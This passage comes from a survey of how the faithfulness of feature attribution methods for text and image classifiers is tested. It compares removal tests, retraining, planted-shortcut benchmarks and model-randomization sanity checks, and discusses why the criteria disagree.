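| Film reviews | 0.129, 0.097 | 0.142, 0.112 | 0.187, 0.093 | 0.058, 0.330 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.037, 0.122 | 0.059, 0.136 | 0.212, 0.014 | 0.034, 0.122 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.036, 0.052 | 0.077, 0.064 | 0.213, −0.079 | 0.029, 0.081 |
| CoS-E (common sense) | 0.080, 0.217 | 0.124, 0.226 | 0.223, 0.143 | 0.072, 0.224 |
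| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.105, 0.583 | 0.180, 0.472 | 0.437, 0.389 | 0.081, 0.487 |

LIME had the best result in every row on both measures. Attention had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods on every dataset, and on FEVER it barely beat a random ranking. But on film reviews, the words with the most attention supported the prediction on their own almost as well as LIME's top words did.

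The texts in the other two datasets were too long for BERT, so DeYoung and colleagues used a simpler model, which performed poorly. In one of these datasets, the task is to identify what a clinical trial report found. Attention matched the passages that doctors had marked far better than a random ranking did (0.506 compared with 0.014, where 1 is perfect), yet its comprehensiveness was −0.002. We would expect these scores from a plausible but unfaithful explanation, although a model that performs poorly may not depend much on any passage.

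LIME may also have an advantage in this test because it fits its scores to the model's outputs on texts with deleted words, and the test also deletes words. Han and colleagues found the same pattern on tabular data, where the best method depended on whether they replaced features with zero or added noise.

### Atanasova and colleagues' comparison

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) reports a broader comparison that included Shapley values but not attention. The researchers trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on e-SNLI sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets, with five random seeds for each. They replaced the top-ranked 10% of each text's tokens with a mask token, then the top 20%, and so on up to 100%. They measured the model's F1 score at each step and reported the area under the resulting curve.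 A lower area is better because it means performance fell sooner.

A gradient has hundreds of entries per token, and Atanasova and colleagues turned them into one score either by averaging them or by taking the length of the vector (its L2 norm). These are the results for BERT:

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
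| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Gradient, length | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Input × gradient, length | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Input × gradient, average | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |

The Shapley result for e-SNLI is identical to the random one, including its standard deviation, so it may be a misprint. On sentence pairs and tweets, plain gradients and input × gradient with vector length had the best results in the table, though LIME was only about 3 to 5 points behind on tweets. These two gradient methods also beat the others with the other two kinds of network. With BERT on film reviews, no method clearly beat a random order. The test set had only 199 reviews, and the gradient results had a standard deviation of about 9 points across seeds.

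The two versions of input × gradient differ by 20 points on e-SNLI, more than the gap between most of the methods. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. For example, a token whose entries are 0.5 and −0.5 has an average of 0 but a length of 0.71. The choice made almost no difference for plain gradients, but it can move input × gradient from first place to last, so a paper that doesn't describe this step leaves out a detail that can change the method's ranking.

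Leave-one-out did surprisingly badly for a method that measures the effect of removing a word. One possible reason is that Atanasova and colleagues calculated its scores by replacing tokens with zeros but ran the test with mask tokens, so the method and the test removed words in different ways. Another is that leave-one-out gives low scores to words that make each other redundant.

Atanasova and colleagues' results also conflict with ERASER's. On e-SNLI, LIME easily beat gradients in ERASER, but gradients easily beat LIME in their test. The two tests used different models and measured different things. In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues removed at most half the words and measured the predicted class's probability. Atanasova and colleagues masked up to all of the words and measured F1, which changes only when a predicted class does. So the finding that gradients are more faithful than LIME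 does not carry over from one removal test to another, even on the same dataset.

Removal was one of five properties that Atanasova and colleagues tested. The others were:

- whether the scores match the words that people marked;
- whether one can predict the model's confidence from the scores;
- whether two models with similar internal activations get similar explanations for the same text;
- whether two texts that produce similar activations in one model get similar explanations.

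Comparing activations between models is better than comparing predictions because it doesn't assume that two models reason alike whenever they agree. Atanasova and colleagues found that Shapley values, LIME and leave-one-out were best at indicating confidence, while gradient methods were best overall. Shapley sampling took about 300 times as much computation as gradients for BERT on e-SNLI. However, the overall score is an average that includes agreement with people, which measures plausibility. The same study found that models with high scores on the removal test didn't necessarily score well on human agreement.

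### Recent language models

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tests a language model with 0.8 billion parameters on 100 examples. It compares leave-one-out and a random ranking with three methods that delete many combinations of words: LIME, Kernel SHAP and a variant called S1-SHAP. All three consistently beat leave-one-out on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. On e-SNLI, S1-SHAP had a comprehensiveness of 0.664 and Kernel SHAP 0.658.

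On a task in which the model decides whether a patient needs emergency care, the best method depended on the measure. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness (0.455), but S1-SHAP had better sufficiency (−0.124, compared with 0.194 for LIME). The negative value means the model was more confident with only the words S1-SHAP selected than with the whole text.

The paper also measures changes in log-odds, because the model's probabilities on this task were often close to 0 or 1. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is less than 0.01 in probability but 2.3 in log-odds, and the probability of the opposite answer rises tenfold. Comprehensiveness based on probability would make the deleted words look unimportant.

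These results favour Shapley approximations over leave-one-out, whereas both did worse than random in Atanasova and colleagues' results for BERT on film reviews. But the comparison leaves out attention and gradients, and the model is very small by current standards. The comparison also gives the same built-in advantage to methods that learn from deletions.

When a model generates text, researchers must also decide what counts as the prediction. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) holds the prompt and response fixed and scores how much each prompt token contributed to that response. It compares its method with input × gradient, Gradient SHAP, LIME, leave-one-out and one other method on six language models, using infidelity, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a normalized deletion curve.

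Some tests on these models use *soft* removal, in which a word's attribution score sets the probability of keeping it. A method with larger scores then keeps more of the text, a problem described in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026). Suppose one method gives the toy words 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, and another 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6. The rankings are identical, but the first keeps 0.7 words on average and the second 1.4, so the second will look better on a test of sufficiency. The paper corrects for this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of text.

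### Texts unlike the training data

All these tests assume that the prediction changes because the model lost the information in the deleted words. But a model trained on ordinary film reviews may behave erratically on one with a tenth of its words missing, so the prediction may change because the text is unusual.

Suppose a classifier gives a review a probability of 0.9, and the probability falls to 0.6 when we delete "fine". If the probability would fall by 0.2 for any text with a gap in that position, only 0.1 of the fall is due to the word, but we can't tell this from the output. The problem is worse for sufficiency tests, which keep only the top-ranked words. Film reviews in ERASER average 774 tokens, so keeping the top 1% leaves about eight disconnected words.

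Random deletions of the same size also leave strange text, so comparing a method with them partly controls for that strangeness. The control is only partial because some deletions leave stranger text than others. For example, one method may delete whole phrases and leave readable sentences, while another deletes scattered words and leaves nonsense.

The scores also depend on whether words are deleted or replaced with a mask token. In the 0.8-billion-parameter model, using masks instead of deletion lowered S1-SHAP's comprehensiveness on e-SNLI from 0.664 to 0.598 and worsened its sufficiency from 0.260 to 0.383. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* interprets this as confirmation that masked texts are unfamiliar to the model. The sufficiency result fits that interpretation, because a text made up mostly of masks should be especially unfamiliar. The comprehensiveness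 result fits less well, since one might expect unfamiliar text to make the prediction fall further. With masks, the three methods that delete combinations of words still beat leave-one-out and random rankings.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how far a developer could exploit this problem. Texts with missing words look different from complete ones, so a model can learn to recognise them. In the paper's experiments, a detector identifies these texts and changes the model's output on them. On the clinical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations from 0.16 to 0.66 and that of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score on complete texts stayed at 58.2. A high comprehensiveness score is therefore weak evidence of a good explanation when the model's developer reports it.

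The same objection applies to attribution methods that work by deletion. Leave-one-out, LIME and Kernel SHAP all use the model's outputs on altered texts, so their scores may partly reflect how unusual those texts are. A test that alters texts in the same way will confirm those scores. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes instead, but users rarely care about those.

### Retraining after removal

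Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR uses an attribution method to rank the features of every training and test example, removes the top share from each, and trains a new model on the altered training examples. The more the new model's accuracy falls, the better the ranking. Because features are missing from the training examples too, the altered test examples resemble the data the new model was trained on.

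Retraining takes a lot of compute. Comparing five methods at five cutoffs with five random seeds requires 125 training runs. Retraining also means that the test measures a different model from the one the attribution explains. Suppose "excellent" and "superb" always appear together in the training data, and the original model uses only "excellent". An attribution that gives all the credit to "excellent" is right. But when we delete "excellent" everywhere, the new model learns to use "superb" and is just as accurate, so the attribution fails under ROAR, and one that wrongly credits both words would score better.

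The new model could also learn from the positions of the deleted words. Jacovi and Goldberg's classifier could partly predict a model's decision from the positions of the selected words alone, and the positions of deleted words might be just as informative. Accuracy could then stay high even if the ranking had correctly identified the important words. ROAR is better suited to finding which features carry information about a task than to explaining one model's predictions.

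### Training on masked text

Hase and colleagues (2021) suggested instead that the original model's training include texts with missing words, so that the test can use the same model that makes the predictions. Madsen and others (2024) did something similar when fine-tuning models that had already learned to fill in masked words.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extend this to a model's main training in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work at Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. For each training text, the procedure picks a number t between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability t, and trains the model to recover the hidden tokens. The model therefore sees some texts with almost nothing hidden and others with almost everything hidden. Guide Labs reports that the model's average benchmark performance is within about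 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

The main drawback is that only people who control the model's training can use this method. A bank that wants to test an existing classifier would have to train another one, and the results would apply only to the new one.

What a gap means can still be ambiguous even when gaps are familiar to the model. A model that has learned to fill in blanks will use the surrounding words to infer what is missing. Given "This film was painfully [blank]", it will probably still predict a negative review, so "dull" would get a low score even if the model relied on it when it was visible. Like conditional Shapley values, the test measures how the prediction changes when the word is hidden, not how it would change if the reviewer had never written it. A user could want to know either.

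### Normalized scores

A different difficulty arises when researchers compare AOPC scores between models or texts. A score of 0.2 could be nearly perfect for a model whose predictions rarely change and poor for a model that reacts to every deletion. Edin and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed normalizing each score by the lowest and highest values that any ranking could achieve:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

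In the toy model, average comprehensiveness ranges from 0.225 to 0.275, so the order "must, see, fine", which scores 0.25, gets a normalized score of 0.5. Without knowing this range, one couldn't tell whether 0.25 was a good score.

Finding the limits exactly requires trying every order of the words. A text of 20 words has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so researchers have to approximate the limits for all but very short texts. Normalizing also doesn't correct for the strangeness of texts with words removed. If the model behaves erratically on such texts, the highest possible score may belong to the ranking that causes the most erratic behavior.

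### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues propose a definition of faithfulness that deals with strange texts explicitly. It applies to a stated family of *interventions*, such as hiding any one token, and has two conditions:

- *Agreement*: the attribution predicts the effect of every intervention in the family to within a tolerance ξ.
- *Validity*: the model's training covered interventions of that kind.

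For the agreement condition, let Δ be the observed change in the output, measured before the model converts it into probabilities, and let Δ̂ be the change that the attribution scores imply. Then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

This definition is close to infidelity, but it limits the worst error instead of the average. The family of interventions matters as much as before. If we use the toy model's scores as its outputs and allow only single deletions, leave-one-out has no error and the Shapley values are off by up to 0.15. If we allow any set of deletions, leave-one-out is off by up to 0.3 and the Shapley values still by at most 0.15. So leave-one-out passes and Shapley fails for single deletions with a tolerance of 0.1, while Shapley passes and leave-one-out fails for any set of deletions with a tolerance of 0.2. The definition makes a claim of faithfulness specific enough to check, but it doesn't determine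 which method to use.

Madsen and colleagues define input attribution for a single token as the effect of hiding it, so agreement is automatic and only validity needs testing. They argue that gradients usually fail on agreement, because a slope may not predict the effect of a large change. They also argue that SHAP and leave-one-out usually fail on validity, because standard training doesn't include the altered texts.

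An attribution can predict exactly what a model does with garbled text and still fail the validity condition, because the condition is about the model rather than the explanation. Failing it seems right for someone who wants to know why the model classified an ordinary review, but would be wrong for a security researcher who wants to understand the model's strange behaviour on garbled text.

### Why the criteria disagree

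Shanklin and colleagues' proof that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse each other's rankings uses a model with four features. All four are present and the score is 20. Restoring a feature never lowers the score, so the model isn't unusually erratic. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the top two features of each:

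| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one measure. The first exactly matches the effects of removing single features, so its infidelity is zero. But its top two features produce a score of only 1 by themselves, while the other two produce 6. The last attribution therefore does better than the first on both measures based on the top two features, even though it gives its lowest scores to the features with the largest individual effects.

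To show where such conflicts come from, Shanklin and colleagues describe each criterion in three parts. The *comparisons* are the altered inputs on which one runs the model. The *assessment rule* says what counts as a good result for each comparison. The *aggregation rule* combines the results into one number. They rewrite eight criteria in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations:

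| Criterion | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared error of the predicted change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all the same size, replaced by a baseline | Fall in the output, paired with the set's total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Marked words deleted | Fall in the output | One comparison |
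| AOPC | Top-ranked features altered, with more at each step | Fall in the output | Mean |
| Prediction gap, important features | Noise added to top-ranked features | Change in either direction; large is good | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only the marked words kept | Fall in the output; small is good | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top-ranked features restored to a blurred image | The output itself | Mean |
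| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Noise added to the other features | Change in either direction; small is good | Mean |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC share an assessment rule and differ only in their comparisons. Comprehensiveness and the prediction gap for important features are similar but treat words that oppose the prediction differently. If an explanation ranks such a word first, deleting it makes the model more confident, which counts against the explanation on comprehensiveness but in its favour on the prediction gap. ROAR doesn't fit the scheme because it changes the model as well as the input.

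Shanklin and colleagues use the scheme to argue that faithfulness is *incompletely specified*. All eight criteria concern whether an explanation is accurate about the model's behaviour, but a list of scores could be a prediction of what happens when each feature changes, a ranking, or a choice of the few features that matter. We can't check the list's accuracy until we know which of these it is meant to be, and that depends on its intended use.

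Other researchers think some of the criteria are poor measures. Tomsett and colleagues (2020) applied reliability tests from psychology to measures of saliency maps and found the measures inconsistent. Chan and colleagues (2022) compared measures by how often they scored faithful explanations above random ones, which makes sense only if the measures can detect the same thing, some better than others. We can be sure which explanation is faithful only if we already know how the model reasons, as with a model that has planted features.

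Shanklin and colleagues reply that their reconstructions reproduce each criterion exactly, so the criteria must define different quantities and can't be imperfect measures of the same one. This doesn't follow. A thermometer in the sun and one in the shade measure different quantities, and one could write an exact formula for each, but the one in the sun is still a bad instrument for measuring air temperature. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether a prediction depended on a word in an ordinary review has reason to distrust a comprehensiveness score that comes from a garbled review. Shanklin and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting that some choices, such as what to put in place of a missing feature, could count as either specification or measurement, depending on the setting.

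In both the toy model and the four-feature model, we know the output for every input in the comparison and nothing is random or unfamiliar, yet the criteria still conflict. Better measurement couldn't remove those conflicts. These examples show that disagreement can arise without error, but they don't show that most of the disagreement between published results arose that way. The reversal between LIME and gradients on e-SNLI could have come from different claims, different ways of filling the gaps left by removed features, or different models.

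The detector experiment is harder to reconcile with the view that faithfulness is only accuracy about a specified comparison. Deleting random words lowered the model's confidence by 0.65, so the random explanations were accurate about how the model responded to deletion, and on this view they were faithful. Most people would say that the test had failed, because they wanted to know what the model relied on when it read the complete report. Besides a clear claim and a suitable purpose, a specification therefore needs evidence that the model treats the altered inputs the same way as the inputs people want explained.

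## Tests in which the right answer is known

In a removal test, nobody knows beforehand which explanation is right. To create a test with a known answer, researchers can add a feature to the training data that determines the label, train a model, confirm that the model uses the feature, and check whether each attribution method ranks it first. Neely and colleagues, who reject agreement between methods as a measure of quality, accept agreement with a reference ranking of this kind.

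### Planted words

Bastings and Filippova had argued for saliency over attention without endorsing a particular saliency method. They and other researchers later compared several methods in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021). The paper starts from a practical problem for developers. BERT classifiers trained on IMDB reviews learn to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A rule like this is a *shortcut*, which works on the training data but may fail on slightly different data. A developer would want an attribution to reveal it.

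They planted shortcuts in short film reviews (SST2), long film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They copied some of the texts, inserted made-up tokens such as "#0" and "#1", and set the labels by one of three rules:

- *Single token*: "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- *Token in context*: the same tokens determine the label, but only if another special token is also present.
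- *Ordered pair*: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The new texts made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, Bastings and colleagues also put single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that one token alone would not reliably predict the label.

They then checked that the models used the shortcuts. These models all scored at least 99.7% on test texts that each contained a shortcut. Models trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so the answer could not have been predicted from the other words. A model that used only one token of a pair could still have passed both checks, because every test text contained both tokens. But it would have made mistakes on the ordinary training texts that contained only one special token.

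The score is *precision*, the share of the planted tokens that a method puts at the top of its ranking. If the shortcut has two tokens and a method ranks "#0" first and "dull" second, its precision is 0.5. The table shows the range over the three datasets.

| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1 |
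| BERT: gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| BERT: input × gradient | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT: Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT: Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | 0.28–0.79 | 0.27–0.47 | 0.14–0.27 |
| BERT: LIME | 0.98–1 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM: gradient, length | 0.37–1 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM: input × gradient | 1 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
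| LSTM: Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.99–1 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
| LSTM: LIME | 1 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

Ranking tokens by the length of the gradient vector was nearly perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it usually found only one token of a pair. On the toxic comments, one had to go 26 words down that ranking, on average, to find both tokens of the in-context rule. Input × gradient worked well on most of the LSTM's shortcuts and poorly on BERT's. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. The results on one model would not have identified the best method for the other.

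Small choices mattered as much as the choice of method. For BERT, averaging the entries of the gradient vector instead of taking its length reduced precision from 0.99 to 0.41 on the simplest shortcut. In Atanasova and colleagues' removal test, the same choice made almost no difference for plain gradients. The length has no sign, so it can't show whether a word supports or opposes the prediction, and some researchers had considered it unsuitable for that reason. A developer looking for a shortcut can still use it to find the tokens, then change them to work out the direction. Bastings and colleagues think averaging explains why another team had found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

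For Integrated Gradients, the choice of baseline mattered more than the number of integration steps. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps changed little, but using the mask token instead of the padding token as the baseline raised precision on SST2's ordered pairs from 0.14 to 0.71. LIME improved when it replaced hidden words with the unknown-word token instead of the mask token, probably because BERT hadn't seen the mask token during fine-tuning.

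All these results come from one training run per model, and attributions can change with the random seed. Differences of a few hundredths therefore mean little, but the gap between 0.99 and 0.41 is probably too large to be due to the seed.

### Attention and random labels

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested attention, which Bastings and colleagues had not, in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They used beer reviews and a BiLSTM much like Wiegreffe and Pinter's. They gave every review a random label, then changed all its articles ("a", "an" and "the") to "the" if the label was positive and to "a" if it was negative. Nothing else in the text was related to the label, so a model that scored over 97% had to be using the articles.

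Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Over eleven training runs, they received an average of 10.3%. If attention weights showed which words determined the prediction, the articles should have received nearly all of the attention.

In a second experiment, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and the articles in the other half were randomly set to all "a" or all "the". When the informative articles were in the first half, they received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points between runs. Their share ranged from nearly all of the attention in one model to almost none in others. When they were in the second half, they received 12.0%, slightly less than the uninformative articles in the first half.

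These results are strong evidence against reading an attention heat map as a list of important words. But because a BiLSTM mixes information between words, a high weight on the word after "the" may still reflect the article's influence. Zhou and colleagues found that articles sometimes stood out from their neighbours, but larger variation elsewhere in the review obscured this.

Models that select some words and pass only those to a predictor did much better. In the first experiment, nearly all of them selected the articles almost as well as possible. In the second, they also selected some useless articles, especially those models trained with reinforcement learning.

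### Planted marks in images

Zhou and colleagues also tested five saliency methods on photographs of birds. The methods included LIME, SHAP and GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of an image network. The researchers again assigned labels at random, then altered the photographs with one of the labels, for example by blurring a region or adding a watermark. They examined the 70% of models that reached over 95% accuracy. With 200 test photographs, a model that ignored the alterations would almost never reach that accuracy by luck.

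For each method, they calculated the share of the total attribution that fell inside the altered region, ignoring signs:

share = Σ |sᵢ| over the region / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image

The share should have been close to 100%, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would score 40% on these regions.

Noise lowers this measure much more than it lowers precision. The photographs had about 50,000 pixels. If a small watermark scored 1 in total and 48,000 other pixels scored 0.00002 each, the watermark's share would be only 51%, although anyone looking at the heat map would see it at once. So a score of 69% doesn't show that a user would have missed the alteration.

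Two other findings are harder to explain as effects of the measure. SHAP gave more of its attribution to watermarks in large type than to those in small type, although developers most need help with marks they might overlook. The methods also often did worse on photographs without a watermark. A model can use the empty space as evidence for the other label, so a correct explanation would highlight that space.

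Zhou and colleagues then let the birds themselves provide some information. They set each label to match the species with probability r, and calculated how much credit the altered region should get if accuracy is the payoff. With no features, accuracy is 0.5. The region alone raises it to 1, and the rest of the photograph alone raises it to r at most. The region therefore adds 0.5 when it comes first and at least 1 − r when it comes second. Averaging these and dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives

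share of the region ≥ 1.5 − r

If r is 0.7, for example, the region should get at least 80% of the credit. As r rose, SHAP's scores fell for watermarks, as expected, but not for the other alterations. Zhou and colleagues find this concerning in a method that approximates Shapley values. But their limit comes from dividing up accuracy measured over a whole dataset, while SHAP divides up the output for one photograph. These are different payoff functions, so the mismatch may not be an error in SHAP.

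### Data generated by rules

Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021), in *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, report that LIME and SHAP named different top features for 1,527 of 3,916 poisonous mushrooms in a standard dataset, and nobody could say which was right. Yalcin and colleagues therefore generated strings from a grammar, a set of rules for building strings out of smaller pieces. They labelled a string positive if any rule that writes symbols had been used more than a set number of times.

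In one example, the string 11000000 consists of the pieces 11, 00, 00 and 00. The rule that writes 00 has been used three times and the limit is two, so the string is positive, and the correct explanation is the last six symbols. The important symbols are in different positions in different strings, so a method can't succeed by always choosing the same positions.

They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, and compared LIME with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models. TreeSHAP marked more of the correct symbols in every comparison, by an average of 26% to 49% depending on the experiment. Both methods did worse as the grammars became more complex.

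But the random forests also made more mistakes on complex grammars. *OpenXAI* (2022), a collection of tests for attribution methods, points out that a model trained on synthetic data need not follow the rule that generated the data. If the forest had learned a rough substitute, an accurate explanation of the forest would get a low score. Yalcin and colleagues scored explanations only for correct predictions, but a model can make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. The drop in scores on complex grammars is therefore weak evidence that the explanations got worse. SHAP's lead over LIME is somewhat better evidence, because both explained the same forests.

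The known answer can also include more symbols than the model needs. The string 00000000 uses the 00 rule four times when three would be enough. All eight symbols count as the explanation, even though replacing any one 00 piece with 11 would leave the string positive.

Shapley approximations have done badly on other tests of this kind. Neely and colleagues cite work by Camburu and others in which LIME and SHAP tended to rank a token that contributed nothing as the most important. In SHAP's case, this could come from a poor approximation of the Shapley value or from a payoff that gives credit to unused features. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a way to tell these causes apart by providing data with known distributions, from which researchers can calculate the true Shapley values and measure an approximation's error.

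### Checking the answer key

Earlier tests show that a planted answer can easily be wrong. Adebayo and others trained a model to tell dogs from birds in images where the background always matched the animal. The model was accurate on backgrounds alone, so they concluded that a correct attribution should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was also accurate on the animals alone. The model could have been using either, so the correct attribution was unknown.

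They raise a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019). If both the object and the scene match the label, a model may use only the scene, and an attribution that ignores the object would then be correct. Random labels avoid this problem because they make the original content useless for predicting the label.

Most of the training texts in Bastings and colleagues' study had ordinary labels, so the original content was still useful for prediction. When a review contained both "#0" and "dull", "dull" may also have influenced the prediction. To make sure that the planted tokens mattered more, Bastings and colleagues also tested texts in which the shortcut reversed the original label, and got very similar results. This supports ranking the planted tokens at the top, but the correct order of the remaining words is still unknown.

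Researchers can also build the model by hand instead of training it, as with the toy review score, so that they know exactly what it uses. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses a fully synthetic environment for this reason, but acknowledges that its settings may seem primitive compared with real data and the networks trained on it.

### Natural features

Planted features are usually simpler than the ones people want to find. Even going from one token to two made a large difference. Input × gradient had perfect precision on the LSTM's single-token shortcuts but only 0.35 on the in-context shortcut in long reviews. A natural negative review may contain twenty mildly critical phrases, none of which determines the prediction on its own. A method that reliably finds "#0" could still divide the credit among those phrases badly, and the shortcut test has no correct division to compare it with.

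An attribution method can also score perfectly without showing the developer the rule. For the ordered pair, highlighting both "#0" and "#1" is enough for a perfect score, but the highlights don't show that the order matters. Bastings and colleagues accept that such scores don't reveal a model's logic or how its features interact. They also tested only two kinds of model, on English texts with two possible labels. They warn that results might differ for models of other sizes, and BERT is far smaller than current language models.

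Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it on a real model. For example, a hospital that suspects its cancer classifier relies on timestamps could train a second classifier that has to use timestamps, then check whether the method highlights them. If it doesn't, the hospital has good reason not to rely on the method for that purpose, but a successful test is less conclusive because the real classifier might be using something else.

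Another weakness of precision is that it counts only hits. Every text in Bastings and colleagues' shortcut tests contained the made-up tokens, so a method that highlighted the rarest tokens would have scored close to 1 without using the model. Ruling this out requires changing the model and checking whether the explanation changes too.

### Randomizing the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested saliency maps for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the new saliency map with the original at each stage. In another test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that stays the same in these tests can't be explaining what the network learned.

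Plain gradients and GradCAM passed because their maps changed substantially. *Guided backpropagation*, which calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU unit on the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no model.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeats the weight test on images and finds that all methods that leave gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT and its SHAP version, respond to it.

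For the attention classifiers in the 2019 dispute, we can work out the result of the test's first step without an experiment. The attention weights depend on the hidden states and the query, but not on the final layer's parameters θ. If we replace θ with random numbers, the predictions become meaningless but the attention heat map doesn't change, so the map can't be a complete explanation of the output.

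### Signs and black pixels

Integrated Gradients and input × gradient had mixed results. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The correlation stayed high when they used absolute values, and the outline of a bird remained visible in the map.

In a note on an earlier paper from the same group, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) had already objected to the use of absolute values. The earlier paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, had reported that random networks gave much the same explanations as trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly looked at its results for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on a black background. Integrated Gradients multiplies by xᵢ − bᵢ, the difference between the image and the baseline at pixel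 i, so its result is zero wherever both are black. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, so with a black baseline any two networks must agree on most of the map.

These shared zeros inflate the correlation. Sundararajan and Taly showed that two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half the entries in each are set to zero in the same places. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and randomized networks fell to about 0.4. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated random vectors gives roughly the same correlation, so the remaining similarity came from the image, not the network. When they kept the signs of the values, the correlation was zero.

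*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* responded by reporting the results with and without signs. Adebayo and colleagues still maintain that someone looking only at the pictures could mistake a random network's map for a genuine explanation. Sundararajan and Taly agree that such pictures need more careful design. The scores therefore depend on the model, but the usual way of displaying them can hide this. A similar problem could arise in text. The length of the input × gradient vector depends partly on the word's embedding, so a word with a large embedding could rank highly even if the gradients were random.

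### Whether the map ought to change

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that similar maps for a trained network and a random one may both be right. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit, as a trained network does. The similarity could then come from the task rather than from a fault in the method.

They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one task, each image combined a picture from one group, such as an espresso, with a picture from another, such as a baboon, and only the first determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted both pictures for a random network but mainly the espresso for the trained one, so both methods passed.

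This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. The result is less useful for an ordinary photograph of a single bird, because the method's maps for a trained and a random network still look alike. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should explain a model with a method that ignores it, but they doubt that the test is demanding enough to choose between methods. They think tasks with planted answers may be better for that.

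*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues against ranking methods by how much their maps change in the randomization test. It proves that a map of pure noise gets a nearly ideal score on a common measure of image similarity, because two independent sets of noise are unrelated. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they do well. In a test that blurred parts of the image, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, input × gradient and Integrated Gradients, although it ranked below them in the randomization test.

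They also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same. Suppose the lower layers compute φ(x) and the upper layers turn the result into a prediction:

f(x) = g(φ(x))

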